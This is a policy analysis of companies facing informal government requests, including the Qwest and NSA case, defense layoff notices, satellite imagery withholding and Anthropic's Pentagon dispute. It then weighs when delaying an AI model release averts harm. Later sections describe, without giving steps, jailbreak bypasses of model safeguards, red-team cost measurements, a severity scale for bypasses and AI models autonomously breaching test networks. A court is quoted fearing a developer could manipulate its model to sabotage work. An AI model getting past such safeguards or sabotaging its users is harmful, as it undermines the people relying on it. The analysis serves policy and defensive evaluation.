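- In court papers that became public in 2007, he claimed that the NSA had first made an improper request in February 2001, months before the attacks, and that Qwest lost a government contract because he refused.

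Cauley's sources support the claim that Qwest refused. The claims about the February date and the lost contract depend on Nacchio, who made them while defending himself against insider trading charges. He argued that he had expected secret government contracts to lift Qwest's revenue. The jury convicted him on 19 of 42 counts in April 2007 without hearing most of this classified evidence. His claims could still be true, but no court has established that the government punished Qwest for refusing.

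### Lawsuits and the 2008 immunity law

The companies that reportedly cooperated soon faced about 40 lawsuits. In the best-known one, *Hepting v. AT&T*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued in January 2006 over call records and the interception of messages. AT&T argued that it deserved immunity for helping the government in good faith. Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the case that July because he thought no reasonable company could have believed that surveillance as broad as the plaintiffs alleged was legal.

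Federal wiretap law already protected phone companies that helped the government if they had a court order or a written certification from the attorney general that no warrant was required. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2007 that companies had received letters saying that the president had authorized the surveillance program and, in all but one case, that the attorney general considered it lawful. It concluded that the companies had acted in good faith. But the government insisted that the details were state secrets, so the companies could not show a court the letters they had relied on.

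Congress protected the companies from the lawsuits with the FISA Amendments Act, which President Bush signed on July 10, 2008. It required courts to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified, with adequate evidence, that the company had not provided the alleged help or had met certain conditions. A company could qualify, for example, if it had helped with a counterterrorism program that the president authorized between September 2001 and January 2007 and had a written request saying that the program was authorized and lawful. Walker dismissed the cases in June 2009, and an appeals court largely upheld the dismissals in 2011.

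Supporters of immunity argued that companies should not be held liable for trusting the government in an emergency, and that they would hesitate to help in the next one if they were. Opponents replied that the lawsuits were one of the few ways to get a court to rule on the program. Both arguments have some force, but neither would have reassured AT&T's lawyers in 2006, because they could not know that Congress would later grant immunity.

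Good faith toward officials was therefore not enough to protect the companies. They needed a new statute, and its provision for the president's program would not have covered a company that had agreed over the phone. At least one cooperating company seems to have drawn this conclusion early. According to a leaked 2009 draft report by the NSA's inspector general, after the press exposed the wider surveillance program in December 2005, a company told the agency it would rather have a court compel it to hand over call records. The intelligence court issued its first order for bulk call records in May 2006.

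The lesson applies less directly to a delayed release. Federal law protected the phone companies' customer records and, for some violations, set minimum damages of $1,000 per person. No comparable statute gives the public a right to a new model on a certain date. A developer that agrees to wait mostly risks the contract and antitrust claims described earlier. It would be much closer to AT&T's position if officials also asked for users' conversations with the model, because those conversations belong partly to other people.

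## What happened when defense contractors received such requests?

In the fall of 2012, the Obama White House advised defense contractors not to send layoff warnings that would have reached workers days before the presidential election. Lockheed Martin, the largest contractor, dropped its plan to send them. Officials had explained in writing why the warnings were unnecessary and offered to cover certain legal costs, but hadn't openly threatened the company.

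### Why a large customer need not threaten

The government is defense contractors' main customer, so they depend on officials in a way that drug makers and phone companies mostly do not. When an official wants a favor from a contractor, the contractor knows that the official's colleagues will usually soon be making ordinary business decisions about the company.

Awarding the next contract is the most obvious of these decisions. Agencies have considerable discretion when they compare bids, and a losing bidder can rarely show that an earlier refusal counted against it. The NSA's reported hint to Qwest about future classified work was more overt than this.

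Classified work also requires security clearances for the company's facilities and staff. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts seldom second-guess a decision to deny one. A contractor that loses its clearance may be unable to perform contracts it has already won.

Officials also decide which of a contractor's costs to pay. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the contractor's actual expenses up to a ceiling, if they are "allowable". GAO's *Office of Management and Budget Guidance* (2013), a legal opinion from Congress's audit agency, explains that an expense must be reasonable and must properly belong to the contract, among other tests. A contracting officer at the agency that awarded the contract decides this case by case. A big contractor presumably has many such claims pending and wants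 to stay on good terms with the officials who judge them.

### The 2012 layoff notices

A 2011 budget law had scheduled automatic spending cuts, known as sequestration, for January 2, 2013, unless Congress agreed on an alternative. The cuts totaled $109 billion, half of it from defense. The WARN Act generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' written notice of a mass layoff. Contractors could therefore have sent notices four days before the November 6 election, and AP (2012) reported that this prospect had "unnerved" the White House because many of the workers lived in battleground states.

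Lockheed had a political interest in the notices too. In June 2012 one of its executives said that it would probably warn the "vast majority" of its 123,000 employees, although a company memo the next month estimated that about 10,000 could be affected, according to Snopes' *Lockheed Martin Layoffs* (2012). The industry was lobbying Congress to cancel the cuts, and a mass mailing of layoff warnings just before an election would have put strong pressure on Congress to do so.

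#### What officials told the contractors

The Labor Department responded first. In Department of Labor's *Training and Employment Guidance Letter No. 3-12* (2012), dated July 30, it told state employment agencies that contractors did not have to send notices 60 days before January 2, and that doing so would be "inappropriate". It gave several reasons:

- Congress might still avoid the cuts, and agencies had not said which contracts they would reduce. The WARN Act protects workers who are reasonably likely to lose their jobs, not those with only a speculative chance of losing them.
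- The Act allows shorter notice when an employer could not reasonably have foreseen the layoffs. In *Halkias v. General Dynamics* (1998), an appeals court had applied this exception to the sudden cancellation of a bomber program.
- A valid notice to a state must name the site, the job titles and the expected date of the first layoffs to within 14 days. Contractors did not have this information.
- Blanket notices would waste the states' money on help for workers who didn't need it, and would cause needless anxiety.

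But the letter could not protect a contractor from its own employees, who can enforce the WARN Act by suing for back pay and benefits. The Hill's *Obama administration pushes back at defense layoff threats* reports that the industry's trade association was puzzled by an earlier Labor Department fact sheet, in which the department said it had no enforcement role and could not advise on individual situations.

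Some contractors were still considering layoff notices, and some asked whether the government would pay if workers sued. The White House budget office answered on September 28 in *Guidance on Allowable Contracting Costs* (2012). It said agencies would cover court-ordered compensation to employees, and legal fees whether the contractor won or lost, if three conditions were met. The cuts had to lead an agency to end or change a contract in a way that made a mass layoff necessary, the contractor had to have followed the Labor Department's guidance, and the costs had to be "otherwise reasonable and allocable".

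Lockheed announced the following Monday, October 1, that it would send no notices that year. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *At White House Request, Lockheed Martin Drops Plan to Issue Layoff Notices* (2012), the company mentioned the promise about costs and new information from the Pentagon, which expected no contract changes around January 2 and probably none for several months afterward. BAE Systems also held back its notices, according to Federal News Network. General Dynamics said the memo had not affected its plans, since it still didn't know what would happen to its programs. It is hard to say how much the promise about costs mattered, because the Pentagon's information about timing was a good reason to wait even without it.

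#### Was the motive political?

Three Republican senators, including John McCain and Lindsey Graham, accused Obama of caring more about winning the election than about the workers, in a joint statement quoted by ABC News. They estimated that the back pay alone could cost taxpayers $4 billion. Graham added that Obama, as a senator, had wanted to lengthen the notice period to 90 days.

Howard McKeon, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, saw a "threat implicit" in the memo, according to The Washington Times (2012). He thought the government was telling companies to withhold the notices or risk paying their own court costs. A company that warns its workers properly has nothing to be sued for, but the Labor Department had also written that general warnings would probably not be legally valid. A contractor that sent them anyway could still have faced lawsuits, without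 the assurance about court costs that competitors had if they withheld the notices.

According to PJ Media's *To WARN or Not?* (2012), White House spokesman Jay Carney said that political embarrassment was "absolutely not" the reason for the memo and that companies like Lockheed made decisions based on their own interests. Inside Defense reports that Lockheed's chief executive, Robert Stevens, also called the political explanation "absolutely wrong" and said the company would give the required 60 days' notice if the cuts took effect.

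The officials had the better legal argument. Todd Harrison, a budget analyst quoted in CSBA's *Partisan Debate Deepens Over Layoff Notices Before Sequestration*, expected no layoffs in January because the government had already funded the work. William Gould, a labor law professor whom President Clinton had appointed to head the National Labor Relations Board, agreed that mere conjecture did not trigger the duty to warn. But the critics had reason to question the motive. The Labor Department had already explained the law in July, and an offer of money less than six weeks before the election is harder to explain as concern about the states' administrative costs. The request was probably both politically convenient and correct.

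#### What the promise was worth

Lockheed told its employees that the costs of protecting them "would be allowable and recoverable". In September 2013, GAO concluded that the budget office's memo had not committed the government to pay, because it addressed a hypothetical situation and a contracting officer would still have to judge each actual claim. The memo also did not cover civil penalties that an employer may owe to local governments, or raise the ceilings on individual contracts. The budget office had included most of these caveats, so a careful lawyer could have noticed them in 2012.

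Neither the government nor the companies had asked the people who would lose their jobs. "Nobody has talked to workers or their unions," the machinists' union president, Thomas Buffenbarger, told NPR (2012). The workers ended up losing little by not getting notices in November, because Congress postponed the cuts until March 2013 and the notices would have given the wrong date.

### Planet Labs and the pictures of the Iran war

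Planet Labs, a California company that sells satellite images, received a request much closer to the ones that AI developers got in 2026. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Planet restricted its images of the region in steps:

- On March 6 it imposed a 96-hour delay on new images of the Gulf states. According to *US Satellite Firm Blacks Out Iran War Images Per US Government Request*, it argued that adversaries could use near-real-time pictures to endanger allied forces.
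- Later in March it lengthened the delay to 14 days and widened it to the Middle East. The stated purpose was again to prevent attacks on the United States and its allies, as Reuters' *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026) notes.
- On April 4 it told customers that it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict region indefinitely, including those taken since March 9. Shakil (2026) reports that it did so at the request of the US government, which had asked all satellite imagery providers to do the same.

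In an email quoted in The Free Press Journal, Planet said the government had asked it to "voluntarily" withhold images. The company expected the policy to last until the conflict ended, and until then it would release images case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest. Its competitor Vantor had also restricted images of parts of the Middle East, but told Gohd that this was not a response to a specific US government request (*'It probably will start a precedent'*).

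*250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026) reported that by early July Planet had restored access to about 250,000 images taken since March 9. But in November *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) described restrictions covering wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where US forces are not officially stationed. It is unclear whether Planet kept some limits through the summer or brought them back.

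#### Security or embarrassment?

The stated reason is plausible, since Iran was firing at American forces and a fresh picture of a base would help it aim. But it justifies a short delay better than an indefinite one, because a ship or a missile battery has usually moved after 96 hours. After two months, a new picture mostly shows things that stay where they are, such as a damaged hangar. Hiding such damage still has some military value, because Iran would like to know which of its missiles hit.

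Americans might also want this information. Abdel-Ghani, summarizing a New York Times video, writes that images from the first days of the war showed US strikes on civilian targets and more damage to American bases than the administration had acknowledged. The restriction therefore spared officials some embarrassment, whether or not they intended it to.

News organizations were among the first to object, because satellite images are one of the few ways they can check what a strike hit, as TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* explains. Researchers were also losing evidence. One tool for monitoring destruction in Gaza combines European Space Agency images with sharper American ones, without which it is harder to tell what a ruined building was or which weapon struck it. The restrictions also hamper people who monitor Iran's nuclear program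 or assess whether refugee camps are safe.

Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, also objected that China can easily supply images of the same places, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). If Iran can get what it needs from China, the restriction mainly affects journalists and the American companies' sales.

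Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who uses these images to monitor wars, says in *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026) that any government pressure on the companies carries weight "because the American government is their biggest customer". This probably explains why they comply, though Planet may also have agreed with the request, since it had imposed the first delays with a similar justification.

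The government had more formal options. The Commerce Department licenses American imaging satellites and can order an operator to limit its work, a power known as shutter control. In 2001 the Pentagon's mapping agency instead used public money to buy exclusive rights to one company's pictures of Afghanistan. A voluntary request cost the government less and left no order to challenge. Complying did not protect the companies from further demands. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts.

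### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what can happen when a supplier refuses officials. The dispute was over the terms on which the military could use Claude, not over when a model would be released, so it is not evidence about whether delaying a model makes anyone safer.

Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon's wording would have allowed both uses whenever they were legal. Anthropic wanted the limits written into the contract so that the department could not drop them without the company's consent.

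Anthropic refused to change its position, and in February 2026 the government designated it a supply chain risk. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy elsewhere, but the Pentagon went further and barred other defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. This affected companies that had no part in the dispute.

The department relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August, Anthropic won its retaliation claim before Judge Lin in San Francisco, but that ruling resolved only one designation. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin also found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security.

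Anthropic lost the other case on September 25, when the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the ruling allowed the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work. Anthropic said it was considering further review, and the government had already said it would appeal the San Francisco ruling.

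The two courts applied different laws, but they also took very different views of the same fear of sabotage. A company can prove retaliation in one court and still lose its military business in another, so Anthropic's victory in August is less reassuring to other developers than it first appeared.

Officials would have a weaker case against a developer that refuses to delay a release. The majority in Washington relied on the possibility that a supplier might alter a product the military was using, and launching a model on schedule does not suggest that the developer would do so. But officials have other tools, as Anthropic learned in June from the directive on Fable 5. Nobody has shown that the earlier dispute caused that directive.

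### The three cases compared

| | Layoff notices, 2012 | Satellite images, 2026 | Anthropic's contract terms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' stated motive | Avoiding waste and needless alarm | Protecting troops from Iranian attacks | Using the models for all lawful purposes |
| Motive that critics suspected | Avoiding bad news before an election | Hiding the damage from strikes | Punishing a company for its views |
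| Written assurance | A conditional offer to cover legal costs | None made public | Anthropic sought limits on use and did not get them |
| Who bore the cost | Workers without a warning; possibly taxpayers | Journalists, researchers and other customers | Anthropic, and contractors that used Claude |
| What refusal brought | No known penalty, but possibly no help with legal costs | No company is known to have refused publicly | A designation as a supply chain risk and two lawsuits |

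Lockheed's workers and Planet's customers bore most of the burden of compliance, though they were not part of the discussions. A developer that agrees to hold back a model will likewise shift much of the burden to its users. This makes agreeing easier than it probably should be.

Companies that depend more on government business are also less able to refuse. Lockheed earns most of its revenue from the US government and could hardly have survived the treatment Anthropic received. Anthropic sells mainly to private customers, so it could lose the Pentagon's business and keep operating. A developer that takes on more government work should expect the next request to be harder to decline, even if the official making it never mentions a contract.

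## How can a developer tell whether a delay would make people safer?

An official who informally pressures a company may still be right about the danger. Whether waiting helps depends mostly on what people do with the extra time. If a developer releases the same model two weeks late with the same safeguards, and vulnerable software remains unrepaired, the delay only postpones the harm. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point to Fortune (2026) about a temporary slowdown at Anthropic. He wanted companies to use the time for "serious preventative controls", which he thought were still missing.

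### What people can do with the time

During a delay, software makers can repair flaws, the developer can strengthen its safeguards, outsiders can test the model, and the people who would deal with an attack can prepare.

Repairs depend on a defender head start, a period when defenders can use a model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have it. The developer therefore has to give defenders the model during the delay, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing. Two weeks can be enough to find an important weakness. In a sprint of that length, staff at Britain's AI Security Institute used several frontier models to search a test version of their own research platform. They fixed several real problems, including a previously unknown one that would have let attackers impersonate other users.

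After somebody finds a flaw, the software maker still has to write a patch and customers have to install it, preferably before attackers study the patch to learn what it fixes. Software makers seem to be writing the patches. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system that many servers use, had patched more than a thousand in a month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

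Installing updates looks like the bigger problem. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Many of the victims could presumably have protected themselves by installing existing fixes. A two-week delay does little to protect an organization that takes three months to install an update.

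To strengthen safeguards, the developer needs known weaknesses to fix and staff to fix them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of cyber bypasses, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Large improvements are therefore possible, but the two models came out months apart, so the comparison doesn't show how much a developer can achieve in two weeks. The 8.5 percent of requests that got through also matter, because a persistent attacker can keep trying. OpenAI also reruns bypasses from earlier rounds of testing on new models, which a developer should be able to do during a short delay.

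Independent testing takes little time once a good test exists. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the AI Security Institute needed only four days in November to run GPT-6.2 Astra through its hardest hacking test, but had spent five months designing and building the test. A delay for testing is therefore much more useful if the testers are ready to start. For the delay to make people safer, the developer also has to be willing to change its plans if the result is bad.

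Preparing a response means deciding who will watch for misuse, who can cut off an account at any hour, and whom to call at the banks and hospitals that attackers might target. In June 2026 Anthropic was setting up a team to monitor reports of bypasses around the clock. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said companies may have to pace AI development to give society time to "harden". This broader goal is reasonable, but it is a poor basis for a delay unless someone specifies who has to do what, because otherwise nobody can tell when society has finished hardening.

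### Estimating the harm averted

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other available models and tools. A developer can make a rough estimate of how much of it a delay would remove:

> harm averted = expected misuse harm × share added by this model × share not already available elsewhere × share the delay lets someone prevent − harm from keeping defenders without the tool

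- Expected misuse harm is the damage the developer expects from all AI-assisted attacks of the relevant kind over a fixed period, such as the year after launch. To get it, the developer multiplies the damage in each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.
- The share added by this model is the part of that damage that attackers would do with this model.
- The share not already available elsewhere is the part of those attacks that would fail if the attackers had to use another model or an ordinary hacking tool. Multiplying the first three terms gives the marginal risk.
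- The share the delay lets someone prevent is the part of the marginal risk that patches, better filters and other work during the delay would remove. It is zero if nobody does anything. The year starts at the actual launch, so that harm the delay merely postpones doesn't count as harm prevented.
- The harm from keeping defenders without the tool is the damage from attacks that they would have stopped if they had had the model. It is smaller when trusted defenders already have access.

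The numbers below are illustrative. In the first case, a developer is about to release a model that finds software flaws that no rival model can find, and software makers are already using it to repair their products. In the second, the developer would withdraw a model to fix a narrow bypass, though other models have nearly all the capabilities the bypass exposes.

| | Two-week delay for a new capability | Two-week withdrawal over a narrow bypass |
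|---|---|---|
| Expected misuse harm | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Share added by this model | 20% | 2% |
| Share not available elsewhere | 50% | 5% |
| Share the delay lets someone prevent | 15% | 50% |
| Misuse harm prevented | $150 million | $5 million |
| Harm to defenders | $30 million | $40 million |
| Harm averted | $120 million | −$35 million |

The first delay is worthwhile, but the second does more harm than good because even a perfect fix for the narrow bypass would prevent only $10 million of damage, a quarter of what defenders lose. If a rival launched a similar model and the share not available elsewhere fell from 50 to 10 percent, however, the first delay would only break even, preventing $30 million of misuse and costing defenders the same amount.

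That share can fall quickly. By early May, a few weeks after Anthropic restricted Mythos, the AI Security Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on its expert-level hacking tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of them and Mythos Preview passed 68.6 percent, a difference within the margin of error, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The institute thought the recent gains extended beyond one family of models, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

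A model that refuses to help an attacker is less useful to them than an equally skilled model that complies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research organization FAR.AI, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get past the safeguards of four models. The safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model gave harmful answers to 44 percent of 1,849 cyber misuse prompts, while every closed frontier model stayed below 16 percent. Scale AI, which employs all three writers, has a commercial interest in such testing.

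These results suggest that an attacker blocked by one developer can often use another developer's model. However, a harmful answer from a weaker model may not be good enough to break into anything. The developer should therefore ask what an attacker could do with the best alternative, given both its capabilities and its safeguards.

The last term, harm to defenders, is easy to forget because nobody reports the attacks that a missing tool would have stopped. That harm may also be smaller than it looks. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If he is right, general release helps attackers sooner than it helps most defenders, so there is more value in giving a head start to the defenders who are ready to use it.

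### Did taking Fable 5 offline make anyone safer?

The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic's announcement that Fable 5 was returning. Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

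If this is right, almost everything the bypass gave users was available elsewhere, so taking Fable 5 offline over it could have prevented very little harm, however good the fix was.

Anthropic also argued that the bypass had reached only a "safety margin" around the dangerous requests. Its filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, such as looking for flaws in a program, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A bypass that reaches only the margin unlocks routine defensive work, a worse one would unlock a specific harmful task, and the worst, a "universal" bypass, would unlock a whole class of harmful tasks. Anthropic knew of no universal bypass of Fable 5 at the time.

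Anthropic is an interested party, since it wanted its product back on sale and had taken the same position before the takedown. It did not explain how it prompted the other models, which matters because a model can find a flaw much more easily if somebody points it to the right code. The comparison also covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, whereas a cautious official would have worried about what else the same technique could enable.

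Anthropic's new filter blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, but the company did not say how many false alarms the filter adds. Programmers send far more harmless requests than attackers send harmful ones, so even a small rise in the false alarm rate would inconvenience many people.

The filter also may not protect people much. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 passes the request to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, the user may get much the same answer. The filter probably did more to end the standoff with the government than to stop hackers.

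#### What others thought of the safeguards

Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But during the talks, a US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's changes inadequate. These accounts are hard to reconcile. The testers may have been judging an intermediate version at that point, or they may have thought the safeguards were strong in general but wanted this particular gap closed.

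Amazon seems to have taken the finding more seriously at first, since its chief executive raised it with the White House. Amazon later helped Anthropic review the evidence. FAR.AI's result is more independent and favors Anthropic, but it came out four weeks after Fable 5 returned with the new filter, so it provides little evidence about the version officials wanted to withdraw.

The takedown probably prevented very little misuse through this bypass. It also hurt defenders, because Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5, which they were using to find flaws in their own software. The suspected Chinese access to Mythos may have given officials a better reason for the takedown, but a developer would need to estimate that danger separately.

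#### A severity scale for bypasses

Part of the trouble in June was that neither side had an agreed way to describe how bad a bypass was. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a scale with four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models.
- Breadth: how many different kinds of attack the same technique works for.
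- Ease of weaponization: how much skill and effort somebody needs to turn it into an attack. A technique that works on the first try scores high.
- Discoverability: how easily somebody could learn the technique. One that is already online scores high.

By Anthropic's account, the Fable 5 bypass would score low on capability gain and fairly low on breadth. The first criterion measures nearly the same thing as the term in the estimate above for the share not available elsewhere. The last two help the developer estimate how soon attackers would use a bypass and therefore how urgently it must act. For the most severe bypasses, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promised to begin deploying protections as soon as it confirmed the severity.

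Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating in November, modeled on the standard scores for software flaws. With such a scale, the two sides could have argued about something more specific than whether the bypass was "a real issue". But a developer has a reason to give its own model a low score, so a score from the person who found the bypass, or from a government tester, would be more convincing.

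### The case for caution

Officials may have classified evidence that they can't show the developer, such as evidence that a foreign group has already found the same bypass or that a power company is unusually vulnerable to it. The developer can account for this in its estimate. Suppose the bypass in the second example might turn out to be universal, which would raise the marginal risk to $1 billion, as in the first example. Halving that risk would prevent $500 million of harm, so the withdrawal becomes worthwhile if the developer thinks there is more than about a 7 percent chance that the bypass is universal. A specific warning from a well-informed official could easily justify a figure that high, even if the developer can't see the evidence.

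This argument supports a short wait better than a long one, because the developer has the model and can usually check within days whether a bypass is broader than it looks. At the rate in the example, a two-day wait would cost defenders about $6 million, which is a modest price for finding out. The developer can't check who intends to use the bypass, so an official who wants a longer delay should offer some information about that.

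Capability can also jump from one model to the next. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute then built harder simulations. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps on the hardest, Zero Energy, which followed many good security practices and had no deliberate way in. On December 1, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had broken into this network without human help in every run they completed.

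GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its simulations. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

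The test was still easier than a real attack in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that the testers had switched off its safeguards. A member of the public would have to get past those safeguards first. Bypassing such a model's safeguards would be much more serious than the bypass Amazon found in Fable 5, because it could expose abilities that no weaker model has.

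According to the institute, the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. OpenAI gives a model this rating if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. In June, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 below this level. A developer that concluded from the Fable 5 episode that officials exaggerate could have badly misjudged a request about GPT-6 Astra.

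In response, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) advised organizations to expose less to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Delaying a model this capable could prevent a good deal of harm if organizations used the time to follow that advice.

### Delaying training instead of release

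Delaying training may be safer than delaying only the release, because once a model is finished, the developer's staff can use or misuse it and spies can try to steal its weights, even before it is released. But delaying training also keeps the model from defenders and outside testers.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei still considers stopping AI development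 "both infeasible and undesirable", as he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees about how much the pause slows the technology. Using its model, the group estimates that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues during the pause, and with it much of the progress.

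Both could be right, because a six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead over a rival while hardly changing when somebody builds a dangerous model. The estimate also leaves out whatever Anthropic achieves during the pause. If Anthropic makes its weights much harder to steal, the pause could be worthwhile even if it doesn't delay dangerous models. A commenter quoted under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule this out, though they could eventually check whether security improved.

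Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland expects this to matter more. He estimates that if the company continued the practice as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

The right kind of delay depends on what officials fear. Holding back a launch can keep a hacking tool from the public while defenders prepare, but it does little to prevent theft of the model's weights or slow AI research.

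## What does a delay cost, and how does money bias the answer?

A two-week delay might cost a developer of Anthropic's size between about $26 million and $1 billion in sales, depending on two percentages that outsiders can only guess. Customers and other people also lose out in ways that the developer's accounts don't show. A company deciding how to answer officials will naturally look at its own costs first, and these can lead it to wrongly agree to the delay or wrongly refuse it.

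### Who else pays

When a developer delays a new model, customers usually lose only an improvement, because they can keep using the old ones. A withdrawal hurts them more, since some will already have built products on the model. Even in June, though, Anthropic kept all its models available except Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The uncertainty may bother customers as much as the delay. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supports clear regulation but complained in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target."

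A delay deprives cyber defenders of a tool for finding flaws in their own code. Chris Wysopal, cofounder of the security company Veracode, objected to the Fable 5 takedown for this reason, according to *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026). The harm estimate in the previous section already subtracts this loss, so counting it again here would be double-counting.

Foreign users have the least say in a delay, because the officials who ask for it don't answer to them. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that foreign customers might gradually switch to models made in their own countries. Chinese customers have good domestic models, but Europeans mostly don't, so many would have to wait.

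Smaller rivals can win some of the leading developer's customers while its release is delayed. But they suffer if waiting for the government becomes a normal part of launching a model, because they are less able to afford the wait.

### What the developer loses

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about $1.3 billion a week. Only part of it is at risk in a delay:

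> revenue lost = weekly revenue × weeks of delay × share that depends on the new model × share lost rather than postponed

For two weeks, with illustrative shares:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over two weeks | $2.6 billion | $2.6 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Share that depends on the new model | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Share lost rather than postponed | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Revenue lost | $26 million | $260 million | $1.04 billion |

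The high estimate for the cost of a delay is forty times the low one, so any single figure mostly reflects the assumptions of the person quoting it.

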